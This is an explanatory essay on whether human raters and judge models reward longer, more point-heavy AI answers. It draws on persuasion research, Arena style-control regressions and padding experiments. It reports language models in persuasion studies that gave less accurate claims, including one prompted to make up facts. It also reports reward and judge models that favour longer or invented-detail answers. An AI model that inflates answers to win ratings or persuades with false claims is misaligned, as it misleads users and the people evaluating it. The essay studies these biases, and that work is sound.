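| True difference (standard deviations) | Nine against three, all uninvolved students | Weak arguments only, or the interaction |
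|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 28% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 45% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 37% |
| 0.61 | 80% | 51% |
| 0.86 | 98% | 80% |

In 2017, Ebersole and colleagues found an interaction with an f² of 0.025, which corresponds to about 0.63 standard deviations in a balanced design with two groups and two messages. An experiment with 168 students would detect an interaction of that size only about 54% of the time.

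Low power affects how to read significant results as well as non-significant ones. Suppose that the number of arguments changes uninvolved students' attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations. With 42 students in each group, the observed difference has to be at least 0.43 to be significant. Experiments that reach significance will therefore overestimate the effect, and their average estimate will be about 0.56, nearly double the true size. If journals mainly publish significant results, readers will mostly see these inflated estimates.

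A significant result is still evidence of an effect. If the true difference is 0.3, the chance of a significant result in the predicted direction is 28%, compared with 2.5% if there is no effect, so the result is about 11 times as likely if the effect is real. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of a real effect at about 92%. With 80% power, the result would be 32 times as likely, and the probability would be about 97%.

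This calculation assumes that the researchers chose their analysis in advance. Preregistration was not yet usual in psychology in 1984, and there are many ways to analyse an experiment with three factors and several measures. If choosing the analysis after seeing the data raised the chance of a false positive in the predicted direction from 2.5% to 10%, with power unchanged, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2.8 and the probability to about 74%. There is no evidence that Petty and Cacioppo did this, and they had made a specific prediction. A reader could rule it out in a preregistered replication, but cannot from the published result.

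A failed replication of the same size would do little to resolve the uncertainty. If the true effect among uninvolved students were 0.3, a study that size would miss it 72% of the time. Detecting it with weak arguments alone would take about 175 students in each group, or 1,400 for the full design with eight groups. An effect of 0.2 would require more than 3,100 for the full design.

Combining several smaller experiments can achieve much the same thing. If Hornikx and Hoeken's four planned replications each had 168 students in eight equal groups, the meta-analysis could compare 168 uninvolved students who read nine arguments with 168 who read three. It would have 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.31 if the effect were similar in all four experiments. For weak arguments alone, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.43, so even four experiments of the original size could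 miss a modest tendency to count arguments.

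## Length preferences in human ratings of AI answers

The students in Petty and Cacioppo's study each read a single message, but people who rate AI answers usually read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. These raters could still treat the number of points as a sign of quality, and they can easily notice a difference in number when they see the answers together. In most large collections of these choices, raters pick the longer answer more often than the shorter one, but it is much harder to establish why.

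### How raters' choices train and rank models

On Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and then Arena, users type a question, get answers from two language models and vote between them. According to Contrary Research, the site names the models only after the vote. AI companies and researchers also pay raters to compare answers to questions that other people wrote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use such choices to train a reward model, which predicts what raters will prefer, and then adjust a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model. Both methods are now standard, according to *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Arena and similar websites also use such choices to rank models. If raters favour length for its own sake, training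 will tend to make answers longer, and rankings will favour models that write longer answers.

### How often the longer answer wins

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other in 58.7% of the judgements, and that the longer answer won 73% of those.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on people's ordinary conversations with chatbots. Users occasionally see two answers to their latest message and can choose the one they prefer, call both good, or call both bad. Answers that were 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, while answers that were 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These figures do not add up to 100% because users could rate both answers the same.

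Some datasets show a much smaller difference in length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines one in which the chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a gap of less than 2%. But a small gap in averages doesn't rule out a length preference. If the two answers in most pairs are nearly the same length, raters could choose the longer one almost every time and the averages would barely differ.

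In an earlier study, *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected about 90,000 human judgements of AI answers in ten Indian languages. Three raters judged each of 21,690 pairs of answers. They slightly favoured longer answers, and this preference grew with the difference in length until the difference passed 100 words, when it weakened. GPT-4, used as a judge model (a language model in place of a human rater), chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when the difference was between 40 and 100 words. The human raters favoured length slightly more than GPT-4 did.

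Watts and colleagues limited answers to 300 words and suspect that the longest ones contained gibberish, because many of the models wrote poorly in these languages. If so, their raters paid attention to content, at least when it was bad enough. The weakening after 100 words does not seem to happen everywhere. On Scale AI's leaderboard, the advantage of longer answers keeps growing even when the difference in length reaches many hundreds of tokens.

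Newer studies comparing judge models with human raters have mixed results. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a study of judge models in several languages, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 percentage points more than humans did, while two smaller models favoured them by about 2 points less. Human raters preferred longer answers most often in Hindi, one of the languages in *PARIKSHA*, choosing the longer answer as more relevant 85.6% of the time. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found 419 cases in which GPT-4o disagreed with human raters about long answers to questions, and in 248 of them GPT-4o had chosen the longer answer. Judge models are not affected by boredom or time pressure, so a length preference does not require a hurried reader, though the models may have learned the preference from human ratings.

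### The logistic model with a length term

A raw win rate mixes the effect of length with the quality of the models, because a stronger model may also write longer answers. Researchers usually try to separate the two with a logistic model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ × z)

Here β_A and β_B are scores for the two models, z is the difference in length between their answers, and γ is the length coefficient. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. Without the length term, this is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their contests. The sum inside the brackets is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins.

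Each β stands for a model's average strength, so γ depends on how the same models fare when their answers are longer or shorter than usual. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) had fitted a similar regression to a judge model's choices, then set the length difference to zero to predict what the judge would choose if both answers were equally long.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied this approach to human votes on Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS ran at the time. It measured the difference in length relative to the total:

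(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Twenty extra tokens matter more in short answers. Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, and 20/1,020, or 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens. LMSYS then standardised these values so that it could compare the coefficient for length with those for formatting. It treated list items, headers and bold text in the same way.

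In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues refitted the model in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adding terms for emojis and tone. The last column shows the win rate, calculated from their coefficients, of an answer that is one standardised unit higher on a given feature when the two models are equally strong and the answers are otherwise alike.

| Feature | 2024, formatting only | 2024, length and formatting | April 2025 | Win rate, April 2025 |
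|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.238 | 55.9% |
| List items | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 50.5% |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 50.7% |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 50.3% |

For equally strong models, β_A − β_B is zero, so with a length coefficient of 0.25, one extra unit of length gives model A a win rate of σ(0.25) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25)), or about 56%. Extra length can also partly make up for a weaker model. If model A would win 40% of the time with answers of equal length, one extra unit at the 2025 coefficient would raise its win rate to about 46%.

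An advantage of this size can change a ranking when many models have similar scores. After LMSYS controlled for length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. When Scale AI controlled for length alone in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which often wrote long answers, fell from 5th to 10th.

The April 2025 coefficients for length and lists appear to be the latest that Arena has published. Its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which runs to late October 2026, includes no newer ones. The August 2025 entry notes that style had different effects for answers from search tools than for ordinary chat, so the coefficients may not apply to every kind of question.

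### List items as a measure of the number of points

The number of list items is the closest measure in the Arena data of how many points an answer makes, and its coefficient is very small. This seems to suggest that voters respond to length and hardly at all to the number of points.

That conclusion is doubtful because the list coefficient fell from 0.111, equivalent to a win rate of 52.8%, to 0.031 when LMSYS added length to the model. Answers with more list items also tend to be longer, so length could predict most of what lists could. Voters may care about length, and lists may simply be more common in long answers. But voters may also care about the number of points, and length may measure that number better than list items do, since an answer can make six points in six paragraphs without a list, and a recipe can have twelve numbered steps without giving any reasons.

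An independent analysis of newer Arena data found an even less stable relationship. Liu (2026), in *chatbot arena analysis*, tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 comparisons from eleven style features of the answers, without using their content. Word count was by far the strongest predictor. The number of bullet points had a slightly negative coefficient overall, but Liu reports that bullet points and paragraph structure became more important when the two models were closely matched. Coefficients are often unstable in this way when several features rise and fall together, because the regression has little information to separate their effects.

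### Why these data cannot identify the cue

Longer answers often contain more useful information. Suppose raters judge only the content, and each extra useful point adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning. If answers that are one standardised unit longer contain half a useful point more on average, a regression that omits usefulness will give length a coefficient of about 0.25. That is close to the Arena figure, even though length has no effect of its own in this example.

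The model scores do not solve this problem, because they account only for overall differences in quality between models. The same model may explain one answer fully and leave out an important step in another. LMSYS acknowledges the difficulty and gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

Some estimates of length bias do not adjust for quality. *BA-DPO* puts the length bias in MultiPref at 0.99 in log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the odds implied by a 73% win rate (2.7 to 1). The estimate therefore seems to count the longer answer's whole advantage as bias, including any part it earned by being more helpful. By the same method, formatted answers had an advantage of 0.98 over plain ones, and many of the formatted answers were probably also the longer ones.

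Liu's results suggest that differences between models explain much of the raw relationship between length and ratings. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in comparisons between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. The remaining preference for length may still partly reflect quality, because evenly matched models can give answers of unequal quality to a particular question.

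Yang and colleagues' data are an extreme example of this problem. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers then made 1,530 comparisons between them. The lawyers chose the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. That document was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so the choices alone cannot show whether the lawyers valued the better analysis or the extra words. In a later experiment, Yang and colleagues reversed which document was longer.

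The size of the length difference had no clear effect on the lawyers' choices. They chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the difference was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, with a peak of 70.7% in between. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded to which document was longer rather than by how much. A reader might do this because they have only a vague impression of quantity, or because they found that the longer document usually dealt with an issue that the shorter one missed.

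Even if researchers could measure quality perfectly, the remaining preference for longer answers might not come from counting points, because the logistic model does not distinguish extra points from extra words. Raters might also take length as a sign of effort. Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. It suggests that users may have associated the wait with more careful thinking by the model, which would mean that users can favour an answer because of a sign of effort unrelated to its number of points. It also warns that some unmeasured difference between the answers could explain the result.

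### Whether raters are hurried

If the number-of-arguments cue explains the length preference, the preference should be stronger among raters who are hurried, uninterested or unfamiliar with the subject.

Some raters clearly do not read everything. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read while comparing answers and found that they covered only about 58% of the words. Raters who agreed with each other had covered about as much as those who disagreed. The paper takes this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm rating quality. However, two raters who both skim and choose the longer answer will also agree, so agreement does not rule out that they relied on the same cue.

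Yang and colleagues' lawyers spent a median of 1.92 minutes on each comparison, although the instructions allowed up to 20. Each lawyer made three comparisons among the same three documents, which, judging by the reported differences in length, totalled very roughly 4,000 words. A lawyer who took the median time for every comparison would have had to read about 700 words a minute to read all three documents once, so many of the lawyers probably skimmed. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have been quick partly because they used simple rules, such as favouring the longer document.

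The raters in *PARIKSHA* had more time and less text to read. Each judgement took about five minutes on average, and the two answers were at most 300 words each, so raters needed to read at most about 120 words a minute. The average also includes a slower task, in which raters scored single answers and searched online for errors, so the comparisons may have taken less than five minutes. Still, these raters do not seem especially hurried, and they preferred longer answers even though they had to record a spoken reason for each choice.

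Raters' pay varies widely, but it is a poor guide to their motivation. The raters in *PARIKSHA* earned 10 rupees per judgement, or about 120 rupees an hour at five minutes each, which Watts and colleagues describe as several times the minimum wage in India. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from large firms at $1,000 an hour, or about $32 for a median comparison, but those lawyers were volunteering through their firms' charitable programmes. Neither group would bear the consequences of choosing a worse answer.

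Arena users have more reason to care, since they vote on answers to their own questions. On Scale AI's leaderboard, the conversation also continues from the answer the user chose. This makes them more like Petty and Cacioppo's involved students than the uninvolved ones. But users may ask a question out of idle curiosity or to test the model, and about 60% of Scale AI's users made three or fewer comparisons. Most of the questions needed no more than a school or undergraduate education, and 88.6% of the users had a degree, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain most of their choices.

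Some voters evidently make no effort. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users whose choices seemed arbitrary. Random voting would not produce a length preference, because someone who clicks at random chooses the longer answer half the time. Hurry would strengthen the preference only if raters saved effort by judging answers by their length or number of points.

### Time, experience and the length preference

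Yang and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They divided the lawyers' work by time spent and by years of experience, and calculated how often the lawyers chose the document of higher intended quality. Since that document was almost always longer, the figures also show how often they chose the longer one.

| Group | Chose the better, and almost always longer, document |
|---|---|
| Less than the median time | 64.9% |
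| Median time or more | 70.8% |
| Up to 3 years of experience | 74.6% |
| 4–7 years | 74.3% |
| 8–11 years | 67.5% |
| 12–15 years | 68.6% |
| 16–19 years | 63.7% |
| 20 years or more | 55.7% |

The faster group chose the longer document less often, which goes against the idea that hurried raters rely more on length. But the longer document's author was told to write a better analysis, so lawyers who read carefully had a good reason to choose it. Extra time could have made lawyers rely less on length and recognise quality more often, and the second effect could have hidden the first.

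The difference by experience fits the cue explanation better, because the most experienced lawyers, who should find it easiest to judge the content, were the least likely to choose the longer document. But they might just prefer concise work, or disagree with Claude about what makes a legal document excellent. Only seven of the lawyers reported 20 or more years of experience and three reported 3 or fewer, so a few people could have produced much of the difference.

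Time is also an unreliable measure of how carefully someone reads. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that raters took longer over longer texts, with a typical correlation of 0.47 for the same rater, so if researchers simply compare fast and slow choices, the slow group will contain more of the long answers. A choice may also be fast because one answer is plainly better or because the rater reads quickly. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest was a professional reader, and leaving out that person's choices changed the overall result no more than leaving out those of some much slower raters.

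A better analysis would add a term for time to the logistic model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ × z + δ × z × t)

Here t is the time a rater spends per word, measured in standard deviations from that rater's own average. If raters depend more on length when they hurry, δ should be negative. With γ = 0.25 and δ = −0.10, an answer one unit longer would win about 59% of the time when the rater was one standard deviation faster than usual, and 54% when one standard deviation slower.

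Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power would take about 3,100 comparisons if the models are evenly matched and the length difference and time are unrelated. Under those assumptions, the standard error of δ is about 2/√n for n comparisons, and setting 2.80 × 2/√n equal to 0.10 gives the required n. Researchers would need more comparisons in practice because choices by the same rater are not independent. MultiPref has more than 40,000 judgements, so a dataset of that size with reliable reading times would be more than enough. Even if δ were negative, hurried raters might be responding to the number of points or only to the amount of text.

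## Experiments that lengthen AI answers or add points

Experiments can separate length from quality better than ordinary votes can, because experimenters can change the answer while keeping the question the same. If raters use the number-of-arguments cue, extra points should raise ratings whether the points are good or poor, and the effect should be stronger when raters' involvement is low.

None of the experiments below changed only the number of points. Some added words, some added facts, and some changed the whole style of an answer, so how to interpret each result depends on what changed besides length.

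### Longer explanations for the same answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how explanations affect people's trust in a language model. They showed people a question with the model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In the experiment on length, 179 people read explanations that varied in length, with three levels, and in how certain they sounded. The questions were also hard for the models, which answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly.

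The model chose its answer before it wrote the explanation, so the long and short explanations for a question supported the same answer. Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose, for example, that longer explanations raise confidence from 70% to 76% for right answers and from 60% to 66% for wrong ones. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers is still 10 points.

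The participants may have seemed indifferent to quality because they had no way to judge it. Steyvers and colleagues expected most of them to lack the knowledge to answer the multiple-choice questions on their own. People who can't judge an explanation will respond similarly to good and bad ones, whether they count the reasons, go by length or assume that longer answers reflect more knowledge. The longer explanations may also have contained more reasons, since the models could add them. Everyone received a flat payment, so the experiment does not show whether people with more at stake would have relied less on length.

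People can fail to recognise a wrong answer even when it comes without a long explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with difficult questions, which fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. When the model gave an answer without an explanation or sources, participants agreed with it 78.2% of the time if it was wrong and 67.2% of the time if it was right. The wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible. So when readers know little about a subject, their indifference to the quality of arguments is weak evidence that they are counting them.

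### Padded answers, lists and vague claims

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) altered one feature of an answer at a time and compared people's choices with those of reward models and judge models. To test length, they took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o make the answers longer without changing anything else. GPT-4o then shortened the longer versions again, so both answers in each pair were rewrites. Three paid raters judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority choice.

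Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the longer answer only 33.7% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time. The human figure matches 30 of the 89 pairs left after the researchers removed ties and split votes, with a rough 95% interval of 24% to 44%. These raters did not prefer longer answers just for their length.

In one of the paper's examples of such a rewrite, the short answer is that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long answer makes the same three points but adds details about jogging, cycling, resistance training and cortisol levels. It is also written in much heavier prose, which makes it harder to read. People may therefore have disliked the style of the longer answers as well as their length.

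Wood and colleagues also kept the number of arguments at three, but found that longer messages were more persuasive to students who knew little about the topic. Each of those students read only one message, while the raters in the newer study saw both answers together, which makes it easier to notice that the extra words add little. The raters also had to explain their choices in writing, and the researchers told them that careless work would not be accepted. Under the elaboration likelihood model, these conditions should encourage people to weigh the content, so hurried raters might respond differently.

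Bharadwaj and colleagues also had GPT-4o give answers more structure, for example by turning prose into a list. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. A list makes points easier to count without adding any, so someone who relies on the number of points might well prefer it. But a list is also easier to read and search, so a careful reader has good reason to choose it too.

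Another set of pairs comes closer to testing number against quality. The two answers in each pair were roughly the same length, but one made many broad claims and the other explained a few specific ones in depth. The 100 questions were mostly about research on language technology. For example, the vague answer on how researchers have studied clarification questions touched on data, methods, evaluation, applications and future prospects, all in hardly any detail. A rater who counts points should choose the vague answer.

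The reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. People chose it much less often, but these people were three of the researchers, who were experts in the subject and knew what the experiment was about. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that such readers will judge answers by quality, whether or not less attentive raters count points. In every pair, the answer with more points was also vaguer, so the choices do not show how much the judges would have valued extra points of equal quality.

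### Factual claims in political conversations

Experiments on persuasion by AI involve far more people and measure changes in attitude, as Petty and Cacioppo did, instead of choices between answers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Most talked with a language model that tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

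The researchers used GPT-4o to count the factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. A factual claim here is any statement that someone could check, such as a statistic. The number of claims can differ from the number of arguments, because one argument can use three statistics, and another can appeal to a value without any facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight prompts. One told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, while others suggested approaches such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. The facts prompt produced the most claims and was the most persuasive, shifting attitudes by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a prompt that simply told the model to be persuasive. Across the prompts, attitudes shifted about 0.30 points more for each additional claim (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

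The experimenters assigned prompts at random, but not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence also changes which reasons the model gives and how it presents them, so some of the 0.30 points may come from those changes. Results from another method suggest such changes can matter a lot. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the most persuasive of several replies, conversations with open-source models contained 1.15 more claims on average. At 0.30 points each, those claims would add about 0.35 points, but persuasion rose by 2.32, so most of the gain must have come from something else.

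The most persuasive models and prompts tended to be less accurate. With the prompt for facts, 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. Training models on successful conversations made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate, without a significant change in persuasion.

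One group talked to a model told to make up information. This model was not significantly more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary prompt for facts (−0.73 points, p = .157). However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether made-up facts persuade people.

Readers who are indifferent to accuracy may still respond to argument quality, because a false statistic can be a strong argument in Petty and Cacioppo's sense if the reader has no reason to doubt it. Someone might carefully weigh twenty claims, believe several false ones, and be persuaded by the central route.

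### Making the AI write less, and more slowly

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters who prepared in advance and could earn bonuses for being persuasive. The AI systems still shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly.

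In the next experiment, the researchers limited some AI conversations to about 55 words per reply, with a delay of about 92 seconds. They also gave 43 of the debaters extra coaching. The unrestricted AI systems beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted ones did no better than the debaters (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction cut factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

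This experiment changed the amount of text directly, so it is better evidence that something about the amount caused the persuasion. It does not isolate the number of claims, because the words and the speed also changed. Removing 25 claims reduced persuasion by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim, compared with 0.30 in the 2025 study. Later claims may add less than earlier ones, but the studies also used different models and issues.

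Across 13 groups of conversations with human or AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average persuasion. This figure is high partly because averaging removes most of the differences between individual people. When Hackenburg and colleagues analysed the number of claims and the number of words together, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. This supports the view that the number of distinct pieces of information matters, and not length alone. None of the classic experiments could show this.

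But one comparison fits this explanation poorly. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly 3.0 to 4.6. The restricted AI systems made about 12 claims, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, yet were no more persuasive. The debaters must have made up for having fewer claims in some other way, perhaps by choosing more relevant ones or responding better to the other person.

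Accuracy again mattered little. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and counting only the accurate claims explained less of the variation between groups (75%) than counting all of them. People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with how strongly they felt the other side had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

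Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little to the case, more claims may make it likelier that one appeals to the reader, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Only the last is the number-of-arguments cue, and the data do not distinguish between the three. People rated the strength of the restricted AI systems' arguments about 12 points lower on a 0–100 scale, but this would happen under all three explanations.

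A long reply that arrives at once may also give people less opportunity to think of objections. That would reduce elaboration and should make any change in attitude fade sooner. In a follow-up they had not preregistered, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human conversations from 7.3 to 0.4.

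Both effects had mostly disappeared, but the AI effect had not faded faster. It kept 14% of its original size, while the effect of human persuaders kept 5% and was too small to detect. Like Chaiken's ten-day follow-up, this is some evidence against the idea that the extra material persuaded people mainly through a cue.

### Message length in a paid quiz

Longer messages do not always explain why an AI system is more persuasive than humans. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

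Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was human. Claude wrote an average of 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans. Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups could be due to an intermediate factor, in this case word count. When word count was the only such factor considered, it accounted for an estimated 6.5 percentage points, most of Claude's advantage. But the estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 12.2.

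When they added features such as tone and confident wording, the estimate for word count fell to 4.8 points and was not significant (p = .123). The frequency of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" remained significant but accounted for only about 1.4 points. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that length contributed to Claude's success. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 wrote 51 words per question and had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first study.

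The quiz takers chose the answer Claude recommended 88.6% of the time when that answer was right, but only 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. Much of this difference reflects what they already knew, since people who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. People who had seen through one of its arguments were less likely to follow its later advice, which suggests they were judging more than the length of its messages.

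### Involvement in the human experiments

Experimenters did not vary involvement in any of these studies, so the studies cannot show whether the effect is stronger at low involvement, as it should be if people use the number of arguments as a cue.

| Study | What changed | Response to quality | Involvement and ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length of explanations, possibly with more reasons | Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong | Flat payment; many readers lacked the knowledge to judge |
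| Bharadwaj and colleagues, padded answers | Words and some detail | People usually rejected the longer answer | Raters had to justify their choices |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, vague answers | More points, each with less depth | People preferred the specific answers | The researchers were the judges |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Prompts and training, which changed the number of claims | Accuracy made little difference | Flat payment; political issues |
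| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Words, claims and speed of replies | Accuracy made little difference | AI's advantage was larger when people knew less |
| Liu and colleagues | Human or AI persuader | People followed correct advice much more often | Everyone earned money for correct answers |

The closest evidence on this is that the AI systems' advantage over human persuaders in the 2026 study was larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand. It was 7.0 points at the 25th percentile of prior knowledge and 5.4 points at the 75th. A cue would produce this pattern, because people who know less are less able to weigh the claims. However, they are also more likely to be hearing the facts for the first time, so each claim could have persuaded them more through its content.

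The people in the political conversations were probably not very inattentive either. In 2025 they had to complete only two exchanges to get paid, but they continued for an average of seven. A person who spends nine minutes discussing a tax or a housing policy is giving the arguments some thought, even if the outcome will not affect her much. A better experiment would give one group a reason to care about the issue and the other group none, then show both the same sets of few or many claims.

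### Judge models and the information in an answer

Judge models allow researchers to test many altered answers cheaply. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, used GPT-4 to compare altered answers with its own original ones. An alteration that makes no difference should win 50% of the time. They proposed that the judged quality of an answer depends on two things:

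quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers features that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and politeness. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measured it by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

The first experiment changed desirability while keeping information mass about the same. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length but lowered its win rate below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost to the originals. The second experiment used prompts for either concise or detailed answers, with no instructions about desirability. The detailed answers beat the originals, and the originals beat the concise ones.

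This judge did not simply score longer answers higher, or the repeated answers would have won. The results fit a judge that rewards additional information, but also one that counts distinct points, because repeating an answer adds none. The detailed answers were supposed to cover all relevant aspects thoroughly, so they probably had more points as well as more depth, and conditional entropy does not distinguish between these. Hu and colleagues would have needed to compare answers with the same amount of information divided into different numbers of points.

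A 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues comes closer to changing the apparent number of points. They took answers that contained a list and added reworded copies of the items. Two of the three judge models they tested usually preferred the padded answer, while GPT-4 rarely did. The reworded items added no information, so the two weaker models may have treated them as new points or favoured the longer text. All three models are now long out of date.

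More recent judge models can still favour an answer for the information it gives, even when that information is wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied models that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one example, the question asks for a park's name, which is not visible in the image. One answer says so, and the other invents a name and claims it is on a bench. The judge model chose the answer with the invented name, although it answered correctly when asked the question directly.

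Zou and colleagues define informativeness as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply, for example by adding facts, explanations or context. They measured informativeness bias as the difference between a judge's accuracy when the more informative answer is the better one and its accuracy when it is the worse one:

informativeness bias = accuracy when more informative is better − accuracy when more informative is worse

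On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people's choices 66.5% of the time and had a bias of 59.0 percentage points toward more informative answers. The more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of the comparisons. These figures imply that GPT-4o was right about 85% of the time when the more informative answer was better and about 26% of the time when it was worse. If both kinds of comparison had been equally common, it would have been right about 56% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

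Length explains only part of this bias. When Zou and colleagues made the two answers equally long, GPT-4o's bias on the same benchmark fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 40.6 to 33.7. Adding information can therefore sway a judge model even when length stays the same. But informativeness here includes depth and relevance as well as extra facts, so the remaining bias may not be a response to the number of points.

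Of all these results, this one most resembles indifference to quality, because the judges often favoured extra information that was false. The bias was also larger when the researchers removed the image, so the judge models could not check the answers against it. People who cannot weigh arguments should likewise rely more on other cues. But the study cannot show whether human raters have the same bias, because Zou and colleagues defined the human choices as correct.

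### What a judge model's length preference implies

Judge models can prefer longer answers even though they cannot be bored or hurried, so this preference alone is not evidence of careless reading. Human raters may still read carelessly, because the same preference could have different causes in people and in models.

Judge models may learn the preference from people. Developers train many of them on human ratings, so if hurried raters chose answers with more points, a model could learn to do the same. Its choices would then resemble those made under low elaboration, even though the model was never hurried. A model could equally learn the preference from careful raters who chose longer answers because they were better. In both cases, it would learn to associate length with approval.

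A model could learn a similar lesson from ordinary text if detailed explanations in its training data tend to be better than short ones. It would then have learned Chaiken's rule that length implies strength much as people do. The rule stops being useful when someone adds words or facts only to get a higher score.

The instructions given to a judge model can also encourage the preference. According to Zou and colleagues, common prompts tell the model to consider depth and level of detail along with accuracy. A model that favours the more detailed answer is partly following its instructions. To compare judge models fairly with human raters, researchers would have to give both the same instructions, or at least check what the raters thought they were supposed to reward.

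Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of their reward models' preferences in 2,500 examples from the models' training data. When only one of two answers was structured as a list, people had chosen the list 65.5% of the time, so the models could have learned their preference for lists from these ratings. The correlation between length and human choices was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, where people usually chose the shorter answer. The reward models still preferred longer answers, so they probably did not just copy a preference for length from these raters. This preference may come from earlier training or from other features that tend to accompany length.

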